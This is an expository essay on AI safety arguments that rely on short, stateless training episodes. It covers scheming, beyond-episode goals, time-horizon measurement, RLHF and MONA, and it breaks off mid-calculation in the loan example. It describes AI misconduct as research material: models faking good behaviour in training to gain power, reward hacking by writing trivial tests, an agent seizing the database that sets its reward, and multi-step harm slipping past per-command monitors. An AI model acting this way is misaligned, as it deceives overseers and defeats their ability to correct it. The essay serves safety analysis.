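# Safety arguments that assume short, stateless AI episodes

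## Episodes, memory and the four premises at issue

An argument that an AI system is safe usually concerns a bounded piece of its work. For example, a developer might report how often a model misbehaved across several hundred test tasks, or an evaluator might report that a model cannot finish a job that takes an expert a week. Both reports rely on the assumptions that the work comes in short pieces and that the system starts each piece fresh, so people can judge the pieces one at a time. People who make safety arguments seldom write these assumptions down, because they were plainly true in the first years of language models. They are less clearly true of agents (models that use software tools to pursue a goal), because some agents now work for days and read notes they wrote earlier.

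### How a language model runs, and how developers train it

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To produce an answer, software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The prompt is the text the model receives at the start, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once.

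A model retains nothing between calls. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the software resends the whole conversation with every new message. When the user opens a new chat, the software leaves the old one out. An agent runs on the same loop with tools added. The model writes a command, the surrounding software (called the harness or scaffold) executes it and appends the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. The loop stops when the model signals that the job is finished or reaches its limit on time or tokens.

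Developers also use this loop to train agents. After the model has learned to predict text, they apply reinforcement learning. They give the model a task, let it act, score the result and adjust the weights to make the actions that led to a high score more likely. For example, if the task is to repair a faulty program, the developer starts a fresh copy of the program on an isolated machine, describes the fault to the model and lets it work. Automatic tests at the end determine the reward, perhaps 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. The developer then throws the copy away and starts the next attempt from a clean one.

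*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, defines an *episode* as one complete attempt at a task, from a defined start to an end state, which may be success, failure or a time-out. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of the agent's observations and actions during the episode. A *session* is one continuous period of interaction, and the interface sets its limits, for instance when a user closes a window. One session can hold several episodes, and one episode can span several sessions if the system saves its state between them. Chen and colleagues complain that papers on memory conflate episodes with sessions, so that "long-term" sometimes means beyond the episode and sometimes beyond the session.

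A system is *stateless* if it carries nothing from one episode or session to the next. *Persistent memory* is text, files or other stored state that an agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. It requires no change to the weights. A plain text file is enough if the harness puts its contents into a later prompt or lets the agent open it.

Chen and colleagues distinguish persistent memory from long tasks and long context windows, which are easily confused with it. They define a task's length as the number of decisions or actions it requires. Context length is a property of the model, while memory is a property of the whole system. All three can vary independently. A harness can carry an agent with a short context window through a long task by summarising earlier work and discarding the rest, though this risks losing important information. A model with an enormous context window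 has no persistent memory if nothing carries over between sessions. A shopping assistant that stores a customer's shoe size has persistent memory, even though it only does short tasks.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Episode length matters to safety arguments about training because it affects what the reward can respond to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this point in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. He distinguishes two things that people call an episode.

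The *intuitive episode* is the natural-seeming unit that developers choose, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time, counted from an action, over which training directly punishes the model for ignoring that action's consequences. In Carlsmith's example, a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July 2023. Its incentivized episode can be at most six months long, because no weight update could have responded to anything that happened after 1 July. It may be far shorter. If every reward comes within ten minutes of the action that earned it, and nothing later affects the updates, the incentivized episode is ten minutes.

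The definition is causal and counts only consequences that have already happened when the weight update occurs. In Carlsmith's standard case, the model acts, the action later brings in some number of gold coins, and the update comes after the coins and depends on how many there were. If a human supervisor instead predicts the number of coins and rewards the model at once, Carlsmith does not count the coins, because they arrive after the update. One could argue that the definition should include them, since a perfect forecaster would produce identical updates. He adds that developers might use this kind of foresight to train a model to plan over long periods while keeping the incentivized episode short.

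The two units often coincide because, in a typical training set-up, the reward comes at the end of the episode, the environment resets, and an action in one episode has no obvious way to affect another. But calling something an "episode" doesn't guarantee that they coincide. Carlsmith points out that a developer who called the prediction of a single token an "episode" would be making a mistake, because the usual training of language models also rewards computation that helps with later tokens. He worries that his own readers will confuse the two meanings and be reassured when they shouldn't be.

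Even a correctly measured incentivized episode limits only what training directly pressures a model to do. A model trained to collect coins in ten-minute episodes could end up with the goal of collecting coins forever, and it might score just as well. That would be a *beyond-episode goal*, a goal about outcomes after the incentivized episode ends.

### The four premises

Safety arguments use four premises about bounded episodes. Letting an agent run for longer or remember more weakens some of these premises but not others.

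*Reward bound* is the premise that nothing after the episode affects training. In Carlsmith's vocabulary, the incentivized episode is no longer than the intuitive one. In principle, one can check this by tracing which events feed into the weight updates. Suppose a developer trains an agent on linked tasks, so that notes from Monday's attempt help with Tuesday's. If Tuesday's reward also adjusts the weights for what the agent did on Monday, the premise is false for one-day episodes. The premise may still hold, even though the agent has a memory, if Monday's actions get credit only for Monday's score.

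The *capability bound* premise is that the harm takes longer than the model can work. If an act of sabotage would take a skilled engineer a month, and a model reliably fails at jobs that take an engineer a day, the model will not manage the sabotage alone. Evaluators have used measured time horizons in safety claims of this sort. The premise applies to a particular model with particular tools, so it has to be reassessed for each new model.

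*No carried state* means that each run starts the same. With the same weights, prompt and surroundings, the model's thousandth run follows the same probabilities as its first, so a result from testing can hold in deployment. A memory file breaks this premise, and so do less obvious channels. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *Artificial Id* that agents can affect one another through shared files, databases and code, where one agent leaves a trace and another responds to it. He also argues that whether state survives from one trajectory to the next matters more than the length of a run; where it does survive, good behaviour becomes a property of the continuing system, and no single answer or run can establish it. His experiment gives this little support, since it concerns a controller with twenty parameters in a simulated dish and does not test persistence across tasks, but the distinction does not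 depend on the experiment.

*Separability* is the premise that people, or monitoring software, can judge steps and runs one at a time. Within a run, it justifies having a monitor approve each command on its own merits. Across runs, it justifies having a tester count failures and divide by the number of attempts. But an agent might copy a customer table into a scratch folder one day, for a respectable reason, and sync that folder to a public server the next. The monitor could approve each command, even though together they expose the customer data.

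An agent can violate any one of these premises without violating the others. A support bot that keeps a file on every customer works in two-minute episodes but carries state for years, so we can infer little from its memory about whether it could complete a month of sabotage. If an agent spends ten days on one job and its harness then deletes every file, it starts the next job without saved state, but a monitor that checks its commands one at a time may have missed something during those ten days.

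### How long agents work now

The usual measure of how long a task an agent can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve uses the logarithm of human time t, so the predicted chance of success can be written as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the predicted chance is one half.

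In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the frontier time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

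METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is dated 20 November 2026, and its title describes the situation fairly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The headline number is also second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year.

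The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their level, but a capability bound depends on the level. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12 hours for Opus 4.6. She explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed their human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AIs hardly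 rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

METR says the horizon measures task difficulty, though people also misread it as the time for which an agent can act on its own. Agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a week-long task need not mean a week-long run. METR also wants each task to be a connected whole. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A proper long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts. Steps of that kind are the hardest to judge separately. METR launches six independent runs per task, with limits on tokens and time. The standard measure of long work is therefore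 itself based on bounded episodes, and it does not show what an agent could do with notes from its previous attempts.

The numbers are lower on ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times are those of a newcomer to the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of internal research tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore in or just below the two-to-four-hour band, far short of a working week. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like these from OpenAI and Google as proof that the benchmark badly overstates what agents do in practice, and that the gap is widening. METR's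 own update supports part of his case, since Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models had designed for them useful. Naam's point is a good one about office work, but it is less reassuring about harm, because a harmful task could be as self-contained and clearly defined as a benchmark task.

However, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) write in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* that "Deployed agents nonetheless act within an episode: one context window, then a stop." On this account, the user still remembers what happened last time and decides when to start again. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, give no count of deployments and are arguing for a new design, so the remark is better read as an informed impression than as a finding. If it is roughly right, the old premises still describe much of everyday use.

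The same paper shows that it takes little to leave that pattern. Nijkamp and colleagues had an agent reproduce a published reinforcement learning result over ten days, while a person checked in once a day. A timer started a fresh session of the main model, which read its files, decided what to do, saved its state and stopped. This happened 211 times, with 47 context resets, and the main model handed work to more than 400 worker sessions. No weights changed. Early in the campaign, a worker ended its turn before the job it was watching had finished, which left a machine idle. A rule against this went into every later worker's instructions, and after a second lapse the harness enforced it. They call the campaign an existence proof and claim no more for it. Still, anyone who inspected a single session would have seen a short episode with a definite end and learned little about the ten days.

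### The chance of at least one failure

Many short runs can add up to a large risk even when every premise holds. Suppose that a failure has probability p in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − p, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a failure rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% over a hundred runs, 63% over a thousand, and 95% over three thousand. To keep that chance below 1% over a thousand runs, p has to be about one in a hundred thousand. When n × p is small, the formula gives roughly n × p. The formula also applies to the steps within a run, if the steps are independent.

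That condition matters a great deal, as METR's account of GPT-5 illustrates with successes instead of failures. The model's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, METR reports, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied only on the rest. Six tries, or even sixty, would therefore leave about a third of the tasks unsolved. If each try were an independent coin toss, six tries would give a 98% chance of at least one success on any given task.

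Memory also makes runs depend on each other. If an agent writes a bad workaround into its notes, every later run that reads the notes may repeat it, so failures come in clusters and the chance of failure per run changes as the notes accumulate. The chance of at least one failure still can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual runs, whether or not the runs are independent. But those chances must be for runs that start with the accumulated notes in place, which a test that starts every run without notes doesn't measure.

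## Per-episode reward and the claim that training creates no long-term goals

The reward bound supports an argument about the goals a model could pick up in training. Many fears about advanced AI concern a system whose long-term goals give it a reason to gather power now. According to the argument, the usual kind of training does not push a model towards such goals. Developers score one response or one conversation and adjust the weights according to the score, so nothing that happens later can affect the adjustment. A model with no goals beyond the conversation would score just as well. A model that gave up part of its score for some later benefit would do worse, and training would weaken that tendency. Anthropic's risk reports make their own claims about training incentives, but the argument is easiest to examine in the method developers used to turn text predictors into chatbots.

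### Where the horizon sits in RLHF

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes it in three steps. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to turn a prompt and an answer into a number that predicts those rankings. In the last step, the language model answered prompts that customers had submitted, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's number. The quantity that this step maximises is

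E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ].

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response and r(x, y) is the reward. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that response, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the earlier model, which only imitated the contractors. The β term penalises the model in training for drifting far from the earlier one. In the last term, z is text from the original training data, and γ sets how strongly training preserves the model's skill at predicting such text.

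The reward function r(x, y) sets the horizon. It takes a prompt and a response, and has no input for the user's reply, what the user did with the advice, or the next prompt. The paper calls this a "bandit environment", after a class of problems in which each choice produces one reward and has no effect on the next choice. The environment presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, produces a reward and ends the episode. The model still has to look ahead within the response, because the reward for the finished answer also applies to its early tokens. The other two terms add no consequences, since they only compare probabilities of text.

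Later events can still get in by the side door. A contractor may rank an answer low because following it would cause trouble next week, though such a forecast doesn't lengthen the incentivized episode. OpenAI also notes that developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting rankings of the newest model's answers and training a new reward model on them. A model's answers in one round could then influence what the next round rewards. In practice, most of OpenAI's comparisons came from models that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, and the update for an answer used only that answer's score. (Some researchers would shorten the horizon further and train on a person's approval of each single step.)

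### A dilemma over thirty days

A response to a random prompt has little chance to affect the next episode. The argument gets a harder test when an agent can obviously improve its own future rewards. In Carlsmith's example, an agent each day either takes 1 point for itself (defection) or gives 10 points to the next day's agent (cooperation).

Over thirty days, an agent that defects every day collects 30 points. An agent that cooperates every day collects 290, with nothing on the first day, because no agent came before it, and 10 points on each of the other twenty-nine. (Defecting on the last day only would give 291.) Yet on any single day, defecting earns one more point than cooperating. The agent gets 11 points instead of 10 if yesterday's agent cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if it defected.

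The developer's choice of episode decides which of these comparisons drives the training. Let p_t be the probability of cooperating on day t. The expected reward on that day is

(1 − p_t) + 10 p_{t−1}.

If each day is its own episode, the update for day t depends on how that day's reward changes with p_t. The rate is −1, so training favours defection. If the same agent is trained on the same payoffs with all thirty days as one episode, p_t also affects the next day's reward, and the total changes at a rate of −1 + 10 = +9. Training then favours cooperation on every day but the last.

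Training on thirty separate episodes might still have the same effect as training on a single long one. An agent that tends to cooperate keeps getting good episodes, so training could reinforce the behavior that led to them. Carlsmith discussed this with several people who knew more about reinforcement learning and concluded that some algorithms avoid the problem. He said he was still confused about one version of it, in which a good episode brings more reward than the agent expected, and training might strengthen whatever the agent happened to do in that episode.

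On average, the worry doesn't apply to the simplest algorithm, the plain policy gradient. This algorithm multiplies the day's reward by the gradient of log π(a), where a is the action taken. That gradient averages to zero over the actions the agent might have drawn, so the 10 inherited points, which don't depend on today's draw, make the updates noisier without changing their average. Only the 1 point that depends on today's action has a net effect, and it favours defection.

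Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran this kind of test with smaller rewards. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward by half a point at the current step and raised it by one point at the next. An agent that always cooperated earned 0 per step, and one that always defected earned −1/2. Each agent was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. The researchers wanted the agents to ignore the future, so an agent passed the test by defecting. Agents trained with a plain policy gradient that counted only the present reward almost always passed.

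Q-learning sometimes failed, even though it too counted only the present reward. This algorithm keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If good and bad starting points were equally common, the average would be 0 for defection and −1/2 for cooperation, and the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats itself tends to cooperate after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and to defect after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. Each action's average then includes the effect of the previous action, which makes cooperation look better. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up mostly cooperating, typically 80 to 90% of the time, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. In these runs, Krueger and colleagues had given each agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as though it had just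 cooperated. Without this sort of start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

Population-based training, which adds a layer of selection on top of ordinary learning, gave a more general reason for concern. It trains many agents, each in its own copy of the environment, and at regular intervals overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. An agent that has been cooperating ranks above one that has been defecting, because each agent's past actions affect its own later rewards. Selection can therefore favour cooperation even while every agent's own updates favour defection. Krueger and colleagues found that agents learned to cooperate when the population was large and the intervals were short. Cooperation also appeared when they replaced the selection step with a second policy gradient that maximised the reward summed over several steps.

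The proposed remedy was to rotate the agents among the copies of the environment, so that an agent's generosity benefited whichever agent came next. In the dilemma, this cut cooperation to nearly the level of plain training, though it still reached 20% with ten agents and the shortest interval. The remedy didn't work in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training improved predictions faster, but it also caused faster changes in the simulated readers' interests and in which readers kept using the service.

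We can't infer from an agent with one adjustable number how often a large language model would make such trades. But the experiments do show that a developer can't establish the reward bound just by pointing to where an episode ends in the code. The developer also has to check how the algorithm assigns credit and any process that selects among trained models. Carlsmith notes that researchers who try several training methods and keep the best are running a weak form of this selection. He thinks it generally matters much less than the direct updates, which seems right when the selection happens only a few times.

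### Long-term goals that nothing rewarded

Even if the reward bound holds, it is still a large step to conclude that training creates no long-term goals. Carlsmith thinks the most salient reason not to expect beyond-episode goals is that training puts no direct pressure on a model to develop them and penalises them whenever they reduce reward. For example, a model gets a low score if it has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within a century.

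Carlsmith also gives several reasons such goals might appear anyway. Goals don't come with time limits by default. A model can naturally learn the goal "solve this problem", and a five-minute limit on its attempt doesn't restrict that goal to outcomes within five minutes. Developers may even need to do extra work to make a model indifferent to later events. A model may also measure time in its own units, such as tokens or simulated steps, and a limit of a hundred clicks doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days once the model acts in the real world. Or a model might begin with a messy set of preferences and, on reflection, settle on a tidier goal with no time limit. Some people have arrived at very long-term goals this way, although evolution never selected for effects a trillion years ahead. Carlsmith warns against relying much on the human example, since many reflective people still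 choose to focus on short-term goals.

At least early in training, developers can counter long-term goals by offering a model the choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalising it for choosing to wait. This should work on a model that doesn't yet know it is in training. A model that does know, and that wants coins over all time, could take the coins now to keep training from changing its goal. It would then be what Carlsmith calls a schemer, a model that performs well in training to gain power for itself or other AIs later.

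Carlsmith also considers whether training could produce a schemer more directly, by changing a short-term goal into a long-term one because scheming earns more reward. Training changes weights in tiny steps, and each step would have to improve the reward. He doubts that such a path exists in many cases, and compares the change to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his synapses. He doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small steps can't achieve have a poor record, such as the old claim that eyes couldn't evolve.

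A reader who commented on Carlsmith's post objects to the concept of an incentivized episode. The reader argues that the definition identifies only which events cause the updates, and that those updates can encourage a model to care about what happens outside that period. Suppose a developer had excellent tools for reading a model's internal states and gave reward, within ten minutes, for every sign that the model cared about next year. The training would clearly push towards a long-term goal, even though everything causing the updates happened within those ten minutes. The reader would prefer the name "incentivizing episode", and argues that the important question is how reliably a long-term goal goes together with a high score. If the two reliably go together, training for a high score also promotes the goal, just as keeping x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two someone is trying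 to control.

The objection succeeds against the strong form of the argument, which says that training by definition gives no support to long-term goals. Carlsmith had conceded part of it in the post, where he allows that a long-term goal might earn more reward than a short-term one, for instance because it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for the task. A narrower claim still holds, which is that if no update responds to later events, a model can ignore those events without losing any reward for doing so. How often high scores and long-term goals go together in real training is an empirical question, and neither Carlsmith nor the reader offers data on it.

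### Longer episodes

Developers have an obvious reason to lengthen episodes for agents. They can score a chatbot's answer in seconds, but they can't score a week of engineering work until it is finished. Carlsmith considers training in which the updates respond to consequences a full month after an action. He says the basic argument applies to a month just as it does to five minutes, because a month is still far shorter than a trillion years, and training would penalise a model that sacrificed this month's reward for the sake of distant galaxies.

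Even so, he thinks a beyond-episode goal becomes somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks gets practice reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so it already has more of the abilities it would need to pursue a long-term goal. He also has a hunch that a model taught to care about a month is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future than one taught to care about five minutes, though he says he can't justify it.

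Training becomes impractical when episodes are very long. With month-long episodes, a developer gets only about twelve successive rounds of learning in a year, however many copies run in parallel. If the aim is to maximise a company's profit over a year, each result takes a year to arrive, and there isn't time to wait for that repeatedly. Carlsmith expects developers to look for other methods, such as building agents out of models that were never trained on the long-term outcome. Developers could also keep episodes short and base the reward on forecasts.

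This last method keeps the reward bound, but the bound no longer supports the conclusion that training creates no long-term goals. If the method works, the developer has deliberately produced a model with a beyond-episode goal, and if it fails, the model may have learned to please the evaluator instead. Carlsmith adds that rewarding forecasts gives the developer less control over which long-term goal the model acquires than rewarding results would. An evaluator may correctly judge that a plan will make the company successful in three years but fail to notice the harm it will do to everyone else, whereas a reward given after three years could take that harm into account.

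Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, cites the length of episodes to explain why he doesn't expect catastrophe by default. In a June 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he agrees that developers could easily train a model to be deceptive by accident. But he says they won't run reinforcement learning over year-long trajectories, and maybe will go to "a week or a month at most". (His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, is firmer in his summary of the interview, where he puts the limit at a week for now.) Shah therefore predicts that a badly trained model would take whatever opportunities it had to get a high score by the end of the week. Taking over the world, he argues, only makes sense for goals with a much longer horizon. He grants that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and says he knows of no argument that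 rules this out.

Shah may well be right about the default, but the model he predicts isn't harmless. Carlsmith points out that a model which seeks reward within a month-long episode has an incentive to join any effort to seize control of the reward process that would increase its reward before the month ends. Suppose an agent runs an online shop for a month, and its reward is the sales figure in a database on the last day. It would benefit greatly from getting permission to edit the database in the first week, and also from extra computing power or the trust of the employee who audits the figures. The agent could want any of these without caring about what happens after the month ends.

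The short horizon still helps. Such an agent has no reason to behave well for years while it waits for an opportunity, or to sacrifice its own score for a later model's benefit. It has to act within the month, which gives developers more chances to see the behaviour while the stakes are low, and Shah expects developers to notice many problems in advance. But how much protection this gives depends on what an agent could gain in a month. That depends on the capability bound, which changes with each new model even though the reward bound stays the same. Agents also work faster than human employees, so they can do more in a month.

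### Whether long runs fail coherently

Carlsmith and Shah both discuss models that competently pursue a goal, over the month or beyond it. A model might instead fail on long tasks in a scattered way that serves no goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models reason for longer.

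They ran each model on the same question at least thirty times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. For example, a model might pass a programming task's only test in 60% of its runs, with a pass scored 1 and a fail scored 0. The average squared error is 0.4. The average score is 0.4 below the target of 1, so bias² is 0.16, and the variance is the remaining 0.24. The error-incoherence is 0.24/0.4, or 60%. A model that failed every time would have an error-incoherence of zero.

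The study tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. The tasks included answering science questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about a model's attitude to things like being disconnected. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

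Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so sorting runs by length alone can't separate the effects of length and difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion underdetermined for a related reason. A better comparison in the Hägele study holds the question fixed by splitting each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This controls for difficulty but doesn't establish that length causes incoherence, since a model might reason for longer because that run has already gone wrong. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This result also counts against the simple view that more reasoning causes more incoherence.

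Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the objective sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

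Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Critics dispute how far the measure supports this. In the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the pseudonymous RobertM argues that the study switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. The programming example supports his criticism. A model that always fails a test through ignorance counts as perfectly coherent, while a model that deliberately tampers with its tests in the one run in ten where it finds an opportunity adds to the variance. The measure is also a share of the error, not an amount, so a newer model could make far fewer errors of both kinds and still look more incoherent.

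So the study gives modest support to Shah's view that coherent long-term scheming isn't the default, but, as the researchers acknowledge, only for single runs without memory on tasks where the score measured what they wanted. They further divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended, and they believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. They worry that when the objective is badly specified, the second part will become the main source of error as models become more capable and the other errors shrink. The shop agent with access to its own sales figures would be such a case.

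## Approval-directed agents and training on one step at a time

The agent that ran an online shop for a month had a use for database access in the first week because its reward depended on a sales figure on the last day. A developer could remove that motive by scoring each action when the agent takes it, based on how sensible it looks to a supervisor, and never letting the final sales figure affect the score. A request to edit the database would then score well only if it looked sensible when the agent made it. Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents and a later training method called MONA both work roughly this way. They shorten the incentivized episode to about one step, the tightest form of the reward bound. They also need separability, because someone has to judge each step on its own.

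### Choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the idea forward in 2014. An approval-directed agent considers each available action and estimates how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate it after thinking about it at length. It then takes the action a with the highest expected rating:

choose a to maximise E[ rating(a) ].

A goal-directed agent maximises E[ U(outcome) | a ], where U measures how good the outcome is. It can choose differently from an approval-directed agent when the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the move its overseer would think best, even if it has calculated that a different move would win. Christiano accepts this drawback. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so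 the weaker of the two limits the quality of decisions.

In return, the agent loses its motive for long hidden plans, whose steps bring benefits later for reasons the overseer doesn't know. The overseer won't rate a step higher for a reason they can't see, and will rate it lower if they see the reason and dislike it. Mistakes in the set-up should also do less harm. Careless ratings produce a careless agent, whereas a carelessly described goal may produce a capable agent that works steadily towards the wrong thing.

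The rule doesn't determine how the agent reasons internally, so the agent might pursue its own goals while working out what the overseer will like. If the agent searches over whole plans for the one with the highest rating, it may also find a plan whose description misleads the overseer. Searching over single actions reduces this risk.

### How MONA cuts off later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, turned approval into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method is meant to counter *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In the paper, a hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps that achieve the high return together but not separately, such as blocking a security camera and then stealing something.

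Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose its action at step i so as to maximise

r_i + E[ γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + … + γ^{T−i} r_T ].

Here r_i is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. The sum is what makes blocking the camera worthwhile, because the action gets credit for the theft it makes possible. MONA drops the sum and maximises

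r^I_i + r^A_i,

where r^I_i is the immediate reward and r^A_i is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice, the software collects complete runs, cuts them into episodes of one step each, adds the approval to each step's reward and then applies an ordinary update. The update for an action therefore contains no reward from any later step.

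An agent trained this way can still act with the future in mind. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of foresight. One is the optimisation, which finds early actions that lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why they work. The other is the reward, when the person setting it thinks ahead. MONA keeps only the foresight in the reward, so the overseer must rate an action without seeing what it leads to. If the rating depended on the action's real consequences, the optimisation would again favour actions for their later results.

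Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove a theorem about the resulting incentives. They define an agent as having an incentive to control something if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. Such chains pass through every later state and reward under ordinary training, but stop at the current step under MONA. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is, and MONA does not prevent these single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues assume that they are easier to detect than multi-step ones and usually less dangerous.

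The MONA paper also shows that one-step training needn't produce a weak agent. If approval exactly matched the future reward an expert would earn from each position, the trained agent would do at least as well as the expert. If the expert's policy were optimal, MONA would find an optimal policy. Approval from real overseers is a much rougher estimate of future reward.

### Two-step tests with language models

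Two of the tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on tasks with two steps. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards, so they differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted toward the first step.

In the programming task, the agent read a problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. (Flash already solved such problems well, so the researchers prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave training something to improve.)

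After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent had found the obvious exploit. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorts. Over ten training runs with each method, the MONA agents scored lower on their own tests and higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

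The loan task was about hiding information from a monitor. The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. Each correct decision earned +1 and each wrong one −1. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

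0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

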